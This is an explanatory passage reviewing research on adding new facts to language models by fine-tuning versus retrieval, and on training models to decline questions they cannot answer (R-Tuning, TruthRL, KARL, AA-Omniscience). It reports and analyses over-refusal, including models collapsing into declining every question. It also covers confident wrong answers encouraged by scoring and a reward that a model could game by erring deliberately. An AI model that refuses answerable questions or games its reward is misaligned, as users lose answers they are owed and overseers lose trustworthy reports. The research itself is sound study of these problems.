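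The QuALITY texts were probably mostly new to the model. GPT-4, a much stronger model, answered 51.3% of the questions without the documents and 86.1% with them, which suggests that even GPT-4 had not learned most of the content. The smaller model may still have seen some of the texts before fine-tuning, since the dataset dates from 2022 and the model already scored well above the 25% expected from random guesses.

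Later results cast doubt on how far EntiGraph scales and whether it needs the entities. In *Synthetic Mixed Training*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) generated up to 700 million tokens with Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters. EntiGraph and three other methods all levelled off below retrieval. Mixing generated documents with generated questions and answers removed the plateau, and Llama 3.1 8B reached 67.0%, against about 65.3% for retrieval. Questions about unrelated medical documents also improved the results on QuALITY, so the question-and-answer pairs seem partly to teach the model how to recall what it has read. Tang and colleagues used seven fixed instructions, such as to write a case study or explain the text like a teacher. They matched or beat EntiGraph with the same amount of training text, which suggests that the variety of the text may matter more than how developers obtain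 it.

### SliCK and the damage to old facts

A model that learns new facts may start to give wrong answers about facts it already knew. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, using PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, and questions built from Wikidata.

The researchers first sorted the questions by what the model could already answer, using a scheme called SliCK. The model answered each question under ten prompts, each with four randomly chosen example questions. For every prompt, they recorded the "greedy" answer, formed from the most probable token at each step, and 16 answers sampled with some randomness.

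| Category | Greedy answers | Sampled answers | Example | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Always correct | Any | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Sometimes correct | Any | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | Never correct | Sometimes correct | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (journalist) | 17% |
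| Unknown | Never correct | Never correct | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

This is a stricter test of ignorance than the eight-sample test that Aijaz and colleagues later used. If the model had a 1% chance of answering correctly in each of 160 independent samples, the fact would still have an 80% chance of counting as known. After fine-tuning on other questions, the model answered at most 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly, which supports labelling them Unknown.

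The researchers then built training sets of equal size with different shares of Unknown questions and trained a copy of the model on each. They tested every copy on separate questions, so a correct answer had to come from what the model had learned before this training.

The model learned the Unknown examples much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on the test questions peaked after five to ten passes through the training data, when it had learned most of the known examples but only a few of the Unknown ones. As it learned the rest, its accuracy fell. A simple equation fits the results well (R² = 0.86):

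Accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 · K − 8.3 · U

K and U are the shares of the whole training set made up of known and Unknown examples that the model has learned. If half the set is Unknown, learning all of that half should lower accuracy by about 4.2 points. Observed accuracy for such a set fell by about that much, from 43.0% at the best stopping point to 38.8% after 50 passes.

Training on a single category shows where the losses occur. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

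| Training questions | All test questions, best stopping point | All test questions, after 50 passes | HighlyKnown questions, best stopping point | HighlyKnown questions, after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |

After 50 training passes over Unknown questions, the model failed on over 40% of the facts it had previously stated every time. It also got worse at other kinds of question, though by less. For example, training on where places are could harm answers about who founded a company. The best training set consisted of facts that the model could only sometimes state, which suggests that fine-tuning is better at making such facts reliable than at adding new ones.

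Gekhman and colleagues recommend stopping training early or removing the Unknown examples. Both protect the old facts by keeping the new ones out, so neither helps a developer who wants to add new facts. Relabelling the Unknown examples with "I don't know" also limited the damage, but it adds no facts either. The experiment used one model and one wording per fact, repeated up to 50 times, so it shows the risk of repeatedly training on isolated question-answer pairs but does not directly test varied text like EntiGraph's.

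### Limiting the damage

Two years later, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the effect in three newer open models, Llama 3.1 8B and two sizes of Qwen 2.5. They trained each model on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown questions, then tested it on other HighlyKnown questions. In the smallest model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, test accuracy peaked at 93% and then fell to 78% as the model learned the new facts. When the training set contained only known facts, accuracy ended at 96%, so fine-tuning itself did not cause the drop.

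Their remedy, self-distillation, keeps a frozen copy of the model from an early point in training. The training loss becomes

L = L(task) + λ · L(distill)

L(task) is the usual penalty for failing to predict the training answer. L(distill) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the frozen copy's token probabilities and those of the model in training, so it penalises changes beyond what the new answers require. With λ at 1, accuracy on old facts fell by only about 2 points from its peak, and the model learned almost as many new facts as before (within 1.5 points). Penalising changes in the weights themselves worked much less well.

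The researchers also tested why the damage occurs. The model might learn to answer whether or not it has learned the fact, it might run out of capacity, or new facts might interfere with old ones about similar things. They trained the model on invented facts whose subjects had either plausible names, such as a city called "Bergadena", or random codes. Facts with plausible names caused forgetting that grew quickly with the number of facts, while those with codes caused almost none, even with a million facts. Either of the first two causes should have done harm in both cases, so the result favours interference. It also fits the algebra of ROME, where an edit changes other facts in proportion to the overlap between their keys.

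The results of fine-tuning also depend on which layers are updated. When Kaplan and colleagues updated only the attention layers, the model kept 93% of the old facts but learned just 1% of the new ones. Updating only the feed-forward layers gave nearly the same results as updating the whole model. Developers who want to change a model's style without adding facts can therefore update only the attention layers.

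### Early comparisons with retrieval

Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, compared the two approaches on three 7-billion-parameter models. One test had 910 multiple-choice questions about events in the United States from August to November 2023, after the models' original training data ended. GPT-4 wrote the questions from Wikipedia articles, and the same articles were used for fine-tuning and retrieval. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

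| Set-up | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B | Orca 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 48.1 | 35.3 | 45.6 |
| Retrieval | 87.5 | 58.5 | 87.6 |
| Training on the articles | 50.4 | 21.9 | 51.1 |
| Training with ten paraphrases of each passage | 58.8 | 39.2 | 56.6 |
| Training with paraphrases, then retrieval | 83.0 | 52.0 | 82.6 |

Retrieval scored far higher than training for every model. Training on the plain articles barely helped two of the models and made Llama 2 worse, and adding training to retrieval lowered the scores. The events were new to the models, though they could guess some answers from the options. In hindsight, the comparison's main weakness is that its training text included only ten paraphrases, whereas EntiGraph used a 350-fold expansion a year later.

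*Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation* (Kujanpää, Marttinen and colleagues, 2024) describes prompt distillation, a method that narrowed the gap between fine-tuning and retrieval. It uses two copies of the same model, a teacher that sees the document and a student that does not.

1. The model reads a document and writes varied questions about it, along with answers.
2. The teacher receives the document, a question and the answer so far, and computes a probability for every possible next token.
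3. The student receives the same input without the document.
4. Training adjusts a set of small added matrices in the student to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

Suppose the question is who the prime minister is, and the teacher gives "Andy" a probability of 0.60 as the first token and "Burnham" 0.35. If the written answer begins with "Andy", ordinary fine-tuning pushes the probability of "Burnham" towards zero, even though "Burnham" is also a correct start. Prompt distillation instead trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities of 0.60 and 0.35. The student therefore changes less where the document makes no difference. In Kaplan and colleagues' method, by contrast, the frozen teacher only preserves the model's earlier behaviour.

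Kujanpää and colleagues tested the method on about 200 documents from each of four sources, with 1,000 questions per source. They generated 30 training questions for every test question. The table shows the percentage of questions Qwen2.5-14B answered correctly, as graded by another language model.

| Set-up | Amazon reviews | Wikipedia | New York Times | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 16.5 | 61.9 | 31.2 | 16.7 |
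| Ordinary fine-tuning on questions | 78.2 | 90.2 | 87.1 | 71.5 |
| Prompt distillation | 85.5 | 94.9 | 92.6 | 77.6 |
| Retrieval | 87.1 | 97.1 | 94.8 | 81.3 |
| Prompt distillation and retrieval | 88.4 | 97.3 | 96.3 | 83.6 |

Prompt distillation came within about four points of retrieval on every dataset, and combining the two worked slightly better than retrieval alone. The reviews and Reddit posts are better evidence about learning new facts than the Wikipedia articles, because the model already answered 62% of the Wikipedia questions correctly before training.

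Prompt distillation also reduced general ability, though less than ordinary fine-tuning did. On six subjects from MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of general knowledge and reasoning, Llama 3 8B scored 38.3% before training, 34.0% after prompt distillation and 31.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. The score recovered to 37.2% when the training also included general instructions on which the student model had to keep matching the original model. A larger version of this mixed training reached 37.9% and beat retrieval on three of the four sources. But even the basic version took 24 hours on one data-centre processor, for a collection that a search system can index almost immediately.

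### Commercial fine-tuning services

Some companies that keep their model weights secret let customers upload examples and fine-tune a private copy. *FineTuneBench* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested these services on new and changed facts, using three OpenAI and two Google models. The new facts came from Associated Press articles published in September 2024, after the models' training ended, and from profiles of invented people. The changed facts were revised medical guidelines and invented new names for parts of scikit-learn, a programming library.

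The researchers trained each model on question-answer pairs for up to 30 passes. They tested the models on the training questions and on related ones. The table gives the best accuracy reached during training, in per cent.

| Test | GPT-4o mini | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| News: training question | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| News: reworded | 98 | 66 | 56 |
| News: changed date | 4 | 10 | 6 |
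| Invented people: training question | 100 | 99 | 91 |
| Invented people: reworded | 89 | 35 | 19 |
| Medical guidelines: training question | 96 | 60 | 72 |
| Medical guidelines: patient case | 54 | 36 | 30 |
| Renamed code: training question | 100 | 100 | 94 |
| Renamed code: writing a line of code | 18 | 6 | 6 |

The OpenAI models memorised almost every question-answer pair about new facts but could not always apply what they had memorised. One had learned that the temperature at the first pitch at Dodger Stadium on 8 September 2024 was 103 degrees. When asked about the same date in 2030, it still answered 103, although the only correct response was to decline. Training also did not consistently improve the models' answers to questions that compared two invented people, such as which was heavier.

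Google's Gemini 1.5 models failed even to memorise the new pairs, answering at most 6% correctly. They often still replied that no such person existed. Wu and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuning service changed the models too little to overcome their earlier training to decline.

The paper concludes that replacing a fact is harder than adding one, which bears on the question the editing experiments left open. But the evidence is weak because the tests differ in difficulty. Writing working code with a new function name is harder than answering a reworded question about the news. All the models date from 2024, and the study did not test retrieval. It also mostly trained them on a single wording of each fact, which the experiments on small collections show is inefficient.

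### Comparisons from 2026

Unlike Ovadia and colleagues, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) report in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* that supervised fine-tuning outperformed retrieval. They tested Mistral 7B and two versions of Llama 2 7B on more than 10,000 multiple-choice questions they wrote about events of 2024, after the models' training ended. Without further training, the models scored 28–33%, close to chance. Continued training on articles about these events raised this to 32–39%, retrieval to 65–75%, and supervised fine-tuning to 81–88%.

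The last figure probably overstates how much the models learned about 2024. The supervised models trained on questions that DeepSeek-R1 wrote about the same events as GPT-4's test questions. They also had a special output layer for choosing among the options, while the other models had to predict the letter of the answer. Much of the gain may therefore come from learning to recognise what a correct option looks like. This would also explain why supervised training raised accuracy on QASC, an older set of science questions, from roughly 35–45% to around 80% or more, even though the test questions were not in the training set.

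The poor result for continued training also calls for caution, because the multi-hop study trained only small matrices in the attention layers, where Kaplan and colleagues found that a model learned almost no new facts. The study is evidence that retrieval works better than this weak form of continued training, but not that supervised fine-tuning works better than retrieval.

Training has a more convincing lead over retrieval on the cancer-treatment updates in MedKIT, which were probably new to the models. Thede and colleagues found that continued training raised scores by an average of 49 percentage points on the original questions, 36 on reworded questions and 19 on questions that reversed the order of the treatments. Retrieval with BM25 added only 11 points on the original questions and almost nothing on the others. MEMOIR, an editing method with an added memory, did better than training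 on the original and reworded questions (60 and 51 points) but worse on the reversed ones (14).

Retrieval was weak on MedKIT because the right evidence appeared among the top three results only about 40% of the time. Putting the correct evidence directly into the prompt raised scores by 20 to 50 points on every kind of task, including the open comparisons and treatment recommendations that no updating method meaningfully improved. The models could therefore use the evidence when they had it. Differences in retrieval accuracy also explain much of the disagreement between studies, since retrieval beat training on QuALITY, where it found the right article almost every time, and lost on MedKIT, where it usually missed the evidence.

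The trained models also forgot earlier updates, with most losing 20 to 30 points of their gains on them as later weekly batches arrived. SEEKR, which keeps retraining on old examples, retained the most and still scored 30 points above the untrained model on past updates. Retrieval had no such losses, because adding a document does not change the others. In the much larger WikiBigEdit experiment, retrieval also worked better than continued training for a long stream of changes.

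Han and colleagues compared their mixed training with retrieval in six settings, using two 8-billion-parameter models on QuALITY, medical records and financial reports. Training did better in five, and its average relative gain across all six was 2.6%. This is the strongest evidence so far for training on a fixed collection, but the models may have already seen these collections, and the training uses a large amount of text. From fitted curves, the researchers estimate that matching retrieval on QuALITY's 265 documents would take 102 times the original text for a 14-billion-parameter model (about 180 million tokens) and 813 times for a 1.7-billion-parameter model (about 1.4 billion tokens). Both estimates extend the curves beyond the 88 million tokens the researchers used for this comparison.

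### When training is still worth considering

Training can make sense when the prompt has no room for documents or a product has no time to search. Wu and colleagues argue that retrieval takes a lot of computation when many users query a large collection, because the model must read the passages again for every question. However, training also takes a lot of computation, so it saves computation overall only after many questions. EntiGraph trained the model twice on 455 million tokens of generated text. If processing a token in training takes about three times as much computation as reading one, that equals the extra reading for some two million questions with ten short passages each, not counting the computation needed to generate the text. A heavily used model with a stable collection might reach that number, but one that has to follow the news would need retraining before then.

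Training can also improve a system that still uses retrieval. Han and colleagues measured an average relative gain of 9.1% from adding their training to retrieval, and EntiGraph and prompt distillation brought smaller gains. But Ovadia and colleagues measured losses, so the benefit seems to depend on good training text or a method that preserves the model's ability to read documents.

Fine-tuning may have an advantage on questions that need a whole body of material at once. A search returns only a few passages, which are little help if a user asks how a writer's views developed over 200 articles. After EntiGraph training and instruction tuning, Llama 3 8B could compare a journalist's articles on American dentistry and the film *Fight Club* with neither in its prompt. It could also summarise single articles from their titles. When asked for longer summaries, it included more of the important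 points and only a few more false claims, whereas a model trained on the original documents mainly added false claims. But the comparison across articles is a single example, and a search for the journalist's name could have found both pieces. The trained models also failed on MedKIT's treatment recommendations, which is another reason for caution.

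## Training a model to say it does not know: from R-Tuning to KARL

Fine-tuning can also teach a model to decline questions, but this works against the usual way of scoring models, which encourages them to guess.

### When a guess pays

Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with probability p of being right earns p points on average by guessing and none by declining, so guessing never lowers its expected score. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests in 2025 and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

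Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs L points. The average score from answering is then

p − (1 − p) · L

This is above zero only if p is greater than L / (1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, the tester sets t = L / (1 + L) and solves for the penalty:

L = t / (1 − t)

For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3. The 2025 paper misprints it as 2, which would put the threshold at two-thirds. With a penalty of 3, a model that is 80% likely to be right should answer, because its average score would be 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, but at 70% the average falls to 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 and it should decline. A random guess at Adam Kalai's birthday would lose almost three points on average. Giving 0.75 points for declining and none for a wrong answer sets the same threshold.

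### Telling the model the rule

In prompted refusal, the developer tells the model that it may decline to answer, or states the penalty for an error. Kalai and colleagues (2026) added such an instruction to 4,326 SimpleQA questions and tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on them.

The models declined more often as the threshold rose. With a penalty of 1, stating the rule raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But with penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero, so they would have done better to decline every question. With a penalty of 3, a negative score means that fewer than three-quarters of the answers a model gave were right.

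In a consistency check, each model answered twice, compared its two answers, and declined to answer if it judged them inconsistent. With a penalty of 1, the check raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30 and Gemini's from 0.46 to 0.55, but each question took three model calls instead of one.

### R-Tuning and its fixed labels

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, trained models to express doubt about questions they had failed.

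1. The model answers each question in a training set once.
2. The researchers compare its answers with the answer key and sort the questions into those it got right and those it got wrong.
3. They write a training text for each question with the correct answer, followed by "I am sure" if the model got it right and "I am unsure" if it did not.
4. They fine-tune the model on these texts.
5. In use, the model answers a question and then states whether it is sure.

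If the model names Paris as the capital of France, its training text ends with "I am sure". If it wrongly gives 1 January as Kalai's birthday, the text gives the real date and ends with "I am unsure". The original R-Tuning method therefore also trains the model on facts it lacks, and Gekhman and colleagues later found that repeating such facts many times in training can damage older knowledge. Researchers who use R-Tuning for comparison often replace the correct answer in these examples with "I don't know".

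The experiments used models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, the newest of them from 2023. The main score was average precision, which is high when a model's most confident answers are the correct ones. R-Tuning raised the 13-billion-parameter model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, to 68.9, from 51.9 with ordinary fine-tuning. The 7-billion-parameter model gained only 0.9 points, and on one set of unfamiliar subjects it scored lower with R-Tuning (74.6) than with ordinary fine-tuning (78.1).

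The largest model also declined to answer 96–98% of the questions in three sets of unanswerable questions. Before training, it declined only 5–28%, even with a prompt that allowed it to refuse. The researchers concluded that declining is a "meta-skill" that carries over to new tasks. However, these sets contained no answerable questions, so a model that declined every question would have scored 100%.

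R-Tuning labels questions before training starts, but training changes which ones the model can answer. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) measured this with MMLU by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on the examples it already answered most reliably. The model's success rate then rose on 69% of the questions it had initially got right less than half the time. If the success rate on a question rises from 40% to 70%, an "I don't know" label assigned before training still trains the model to decline that question. The researchers consider such outdated labels a major cause of over-refusal.

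### Rewards for three outcomes

Reinforcement learning does not need fixed labels, because it scores the model's responses as they change during training. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. It used GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same question. If one attempt declines and another is wrong, declining has the higher reward, so training makes it more likely. If both counted equally as failures, the model would learn nothing from comparing them.

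On four sets of questions without retrieval, their method cut Llama 3.1 8B's wrong answers from 53.1% to 20.5%, while correct answers fell only from 32.1% to 31.0%. With the "I don't know" version of R-Tuning, the model gave 33.5% wrong answers and 19.9% correct ones.

By the formula above, a penalty of 1 sets the threshold at 50%. Other researchers vary the reward for declining. In *TIAR* (2026), the reward rises from 0 when half of a model's attempts at a question succeed to 1 when all fail. Zhang and colleagues adjust the reward similarly for search agents. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for declining can greatly reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, especially in larger models.

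### How a model learns to decline everything

Training with three-way rewards can also fail. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions with the same rewards of 1, 0 and −1. The model's accuracy dropped early in training, and with the smallest batches it soon declined every question. Once all attempts at a question are refusals, they earn the same reward, so the model stops learning.

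They traced this "abstention trap" to groups of attempts that contain only wrong answers and refusals, which were common at the start. Suppose six of eight attempts are wrong and two decline. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives each refusal an advantage of 1.73. Cutting the reward for declining from 0 to −0.9 does not help, because the rescaling gives 1.73 whenever declining earns more than a wrong answer.

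Developers usually also penalise the model for moving away from its original behaviour, which should stop such a drift. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action*, show why this penalty can fail. Let s be the probability of answering and v its log-odds, log(s / (1 − s)). Training on one question then changes v in proportion to

s(1 − s) · [m − β(v − v₀)]

where m is the average score from answering, v₀ is the starting value of v and β is the strength of the penalty. The factor s(1 − s) multiplies both the reward and the penalty. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand attempts. By then, the force pulling the model back towards its original behaviour is 250 times weaker for the same distance.

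If each question had its own v, the model could still learn to answer the ones it knows. In a real model, questions share weights, so training on many hard questions can lower the probability of answering easy ones. In their analysis, this happens only if answering every question would lose points on average. Gao and colleagues' training run meets this condition. Llama could answer about 40% of the training questions, so answering them all would have earned about 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 points per question.

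Che and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen2.5-1.5B, using training questions chosen to meet the condition. Within ten training steps, the model's median probability of answering 500 other questions, all of which it could answer well, fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less. When forced to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time. The median stayed at 1.000 when the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard training questions, which is strong evidence that those questions caused the collapse. In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model collapsed just as quickly and began to recover only after more than 6,000 steps.

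TruthRL's results show that collapse can be avoided. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) even gave declining the same reward as a correct answer, which on its own would favour declining every uncertain question. But with a moderate penalty for departing from the original model, accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms.

Another solution is to make the model answer every question during training and report its confidence c, then let the product withhold answers below a chosen threshold. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) trains models this way, using a reward for correctness plus a Brier score, which penalises the squared gap between confidence and outcome. Che and colleagues write the reward as

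α · Y + 1 − (Y − c)²

where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is the weight on correctness. The first term is essential. Without it, a model that is right 40% of the time and reports c = 0.4 earns 0.76 on average, but it could earn 1 by always answering wrongly and reporting c = 0. With α at 2, the honest attempt earns 1.56 and the deliberate error still earns 1.

In the 7-billion-parameter run, the researchers used a threshold on the model's trained confidence to decide which questions it should answer. The model answered 98% of the test questions, and its accuracy was 94%. The researchers read the confidence from the model's internal activity, so the result does not show that the model could reliably state its confidence in words.

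### How KARL estimates what the model knows

KARL keeps declining as an action but changes when it earns a reward. For each training question, the current model makes eight attempts.

- If at least one attempt is correct, the question counts as solvable. A correct answer earns 1, and both a wrong answer and a refusal earn −1.
- If no attempt is correct, declining earns 1 and a wrong answer earns −1.

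The estimate therefore changes with the model, unlike R-Tuning's labels. It is also lenient, because a model that answers a question correctly only 10% of the time has a 57% chance of getting it right at least once in eight attempts.

A rough calculation gives KARL's threshold for answering. Let q be the chance of a correct answer, and suppose the other seven attempts all give answers. Before any rescaling, answering earns 2q − 1 on average. Declining earns 1 if the other seven are all wrong and −1 otherwise, which averages 2(1 − q)⁷ − 1. The two averages are equal when q is about 0.20, so KARL should answer many questions that a model trained with three-way rewards and a 50% threshold would decline.

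With four attempts instead of eight, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 32%. Llama did decline more often, at 56.8% compared with 40.6% for eight attempts. Using 16 attempts should have made it decline less often, but the rate hardly changed.

The reward for unsolvable questions could still lead to the abstention trap, so Gao and colleagues divide training into two equal stages. In the first, they score half of the questions with a simpler reward that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Under this reward, a group with only wrong answers and refusals has no effect on the model. They score the other half with the KARL reward, which keeps the model from forgetting how to decline. In the second stage, they use the KARL reward for all questions.

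Both parts of the first stage matter. When trained with the KARL reward alone from the start, Llama answered only 36.0% of questions correctly. When the first stage used only the simpler reward, Llama stopped declining to answer and never started again, because it no longer produced any refusals for the second stage to reward.

### KARL against R-Tuning and three-way rewards

Gao and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B on 19,200 questions from Natural Questions. The table shows results, in per cent, on other questions from that dataset. "Accuracy only" means a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for everything else.

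| Method | Llama: correct | Llama: declined | Llama: wrong | Qwen: correct | Qwen: declined | Qwen: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted refusal | 38.7 | 6.0 | 55.3 | 23.0 | 32.5 | 44.5 |
| R-Tuning | 24.8 | 56.8 | 18.4 | 9.3 | 87.4 | 3.3 |
| Accuracy only | 56.3 | 0.0 | 43.7 | 37.0 | 0.0 | 63.0 |
| Three-way reward | 34.9 | 53.6 | 11.5 | 11.9 | 83.0 | 5.1 |
| KARL | 42.7 | 40.6 | 16.7 | 26.3 | 49.5 | 24.2 |

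KARL was the only method that both taught the models to decline more often and gave more correct answers than prompting. But it gave more wrong answers than three-way rewards did, especially on Qwen.

Whether this is an improvement depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. Gao and colleagues combine the three outcomes into a reliability score, and KARL ranks first on both models. With a penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer, KARL gets 26.0 points per hundred questions on Llama, against 23.4 for the three-way reward. On Qwen, KARL gets only 2.1, against 6.8. With a penalty of 3, the three-way reward does better on both models. KARL therefore suits uses in which a missing answer is almost as bad as a wrong one.

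The three-way results are also less favourable than those Wei and colleagues reported. In their experiment, training barely changed Llama's accuracy on Natural Questions, from 43.9% to 43.8%, though 30.9% of its answers were still wrong. The version Gao and colleagues trained was more cautious, giving fewer correct answers and far fewer wrong ones.

KARL also worked on question sets that the models had not trained on. The table gives the percentages of questions that Llama answered correctly and incorrectly, in that order. Llama declined to answer the rest.

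| Question set | Prompted refusal | R-Tuning | Three-way reward | KARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 71.6 / 27.1 | 55.4 / 8.7 | 61.4 / 6.3 | 67.9 / 8.6 |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 55.8 / 43.9 | 27.9 / 6.5 | 39.0 / 4.0 | 57.7 / 9.5 |
| ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science) | 81.7 / 18.0 | 10.3 / 1.9 | 71.9 / 10.0 | 80.0 / 10.9 |

On BioASQ, KARL cut wrong answers by more than three-quarters without losing correct ones. The benefit was smaller with Qwen, where wrong answers fell from 35.0% to 21.8% on BioASQ and from 11.1% to 10.5% on ARC-Challenge. In that last case, the three-way reward had a better reliability score than KARL.

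The results depend on how many of the training questions the model can already answer. When Llama could already answer about 90% of them, it hardly learned to decline, and 51.0% of its answers to the test questions were wrong. When it could answer only about 10%, KARL worked nearly as well as usual.

When a language model graded each response as correct, wrong or a refusal, training produced ambiguous responses that could pass as either an answer or an expression of doubt. Gao and colleagues therefore identified refusals by fixed phrases such as "I don't know" and sent only the other responses to the grader. Their method is designed for short answers, and they note that longer ones would need a finer-grained reward.

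### How much refusal is too much

R-Tuning caused clear over-refusal in Llama. The model declined 87.8% of ARC-Challenge questions after training, although it had answered 81.7% correctly before. Refusal training can also lower accuracy on tasks that mainly require reasoning. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems, the three-way reward lowered Llama's accuracy from 64.3% to 53.4%, while KARL lowered it only to 62.5%.

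The number of excessive refusals is harder to determine on Natural Questions. The model trained only for accuracy answered 13.6 percentage points more questions correctly than KARL. If all of these came from the 40.6% of questions that KARL declined, guessing would have succeeded on about a third of the declined questions. Declining them therefore lost points under ordinary scoring, but was right on average if a wrong answer loses one point, because the chance of success was below 50%. The model might still have answered some of them reliably, so a proper test should force it to answer each question it declined, as Che and colleagues did.

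### Sensing ignorance or recognising hard topics

A model that declines at the right times may be detecting that it lacks a particular fact, or it may have learned that some kinds of questions, such as those about the birthdays of little-known people, usually lead to errors. Ordinary tests cannot easily distinguish these explanations because different models tend to lack the same facts, as Aijaz and colleagues found.

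The R-Tuning researchers gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the questions that a LLaMA model had failed and those it had answered correctly. On most of the datasets, GPT-3.5's answers varied more on the questions LLaMA had failed, which suggests that both models found some of the same questions hard. R-Tuning may therefore partly teach a model which questions are hard for models in general.

*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) describes a more direct test. Researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3 70B to predict whether their own and each other's answers to MMLU questions were correct. Neither had an advantage in predicting its own correctness, and Qwen predicted Llama's correctness better than Llama did. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by estimating how much of a prediction comes from cues in the question.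 After accounting for those cues, the model's self-awareness contributed much less than earlier studies had reported.

There is also evidence that models have some access to information about themselves. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites Kadavath and colleagues' finding that larger models judge the correctness of their own answers well and that training can teach several models to predict whether they know an answer. However, a model could also do well on such a test by learning which topics are hard.

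Comparisons between models avoid that problem. *Looking Inward* (2024) reports evidence that models can predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations using information that their training data does not provide. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its answers were more useful for predicting its behaviour than explanations from other models that had given the same answers. This held even for Gemma 3, which did not reason before answering. But both studies concern behaviour in general, while the test with Qwen and Llama directly measured whether models know if their answers are correct. The evidence that models have a private sense of which facts they do not know is therefore weaker than the evidence that they use cues in the question.

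KARL's success on biomedical questions shows that the model learned more than a list of topics from Natural Questions. But in both sets, rare names and technical terms could help it predict which questions it will get wrong, so the result does not settle whether the model recognizes gaps in its knowledge or reacts to the wording of the question.

A model that decides whether to answer by how hard a topic looks may misjudge what it knows. If a company fine-tunes it on manuals for an obscure machine, it may decline questions it can now answer. It may also confidently name Keir Starmer as prime minister even if he has left office, because questions about prime ministers look easy.

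## How often current models decline: AA-Omniscience and AbstentionBench

Gao and colleagues tested KARL only on small open models. Two benchmarks measure how often a wider range of models decline to answer, including the commercial ones most people use. AA-Omniscience covers facts a model may not have learned, and AbstentionBench covers questions that nobody could properly answer as worded.

### How AA-Omniscience keeps score

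*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests 36 models on 6,000 closed-book questions. It comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering, and filtered out ambiguous and easy ones. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The instructions tell the model that declining is better than being wrong, so it should answer only if it is confident.

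A second model then sorts the responses into four groups. For coal coke, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that the model is not certain counts as no attempt. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of responses in these groups, then

Net score = 100 · (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The net score subtracts a point for each wrong answer, so answering raises a model's expected score only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. The hallucination rate covers only the questions that the model did not answer correctly. A rate of 50% means that the model gave a wrong answer to half of those questions, not that half of all its answers were false.

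### Knowing more and declining more

Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort leads the current version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, v1.1, with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The net score is accuracy minus the percentage of wrong answers, so the model answered 12% of the questions wrong. It declined or gave a partial answer on only about 9%. Its hallucination rate, which is wrong answers as a share of all responses that were not correct, is therefore 12/21, or about 57%. (The published figures are rounded, so the true rate could be from 51% to 63%.)

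Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, but its accuracy must be well below that of Fable, which gets its high net score by answering more questions correctly. The three highest net scores, from 64 to 67, all belong to Fable at different effort settings. With an accuracy of A%, Carbon's net score is A − 0.04 · (100 − A), which passes 64 when A reaches about 65. Carbon therefore can't have answered much more than 65% of the questions correctly. It must have kept its hallucination rate low by declining or only partly answering at least a third of them.

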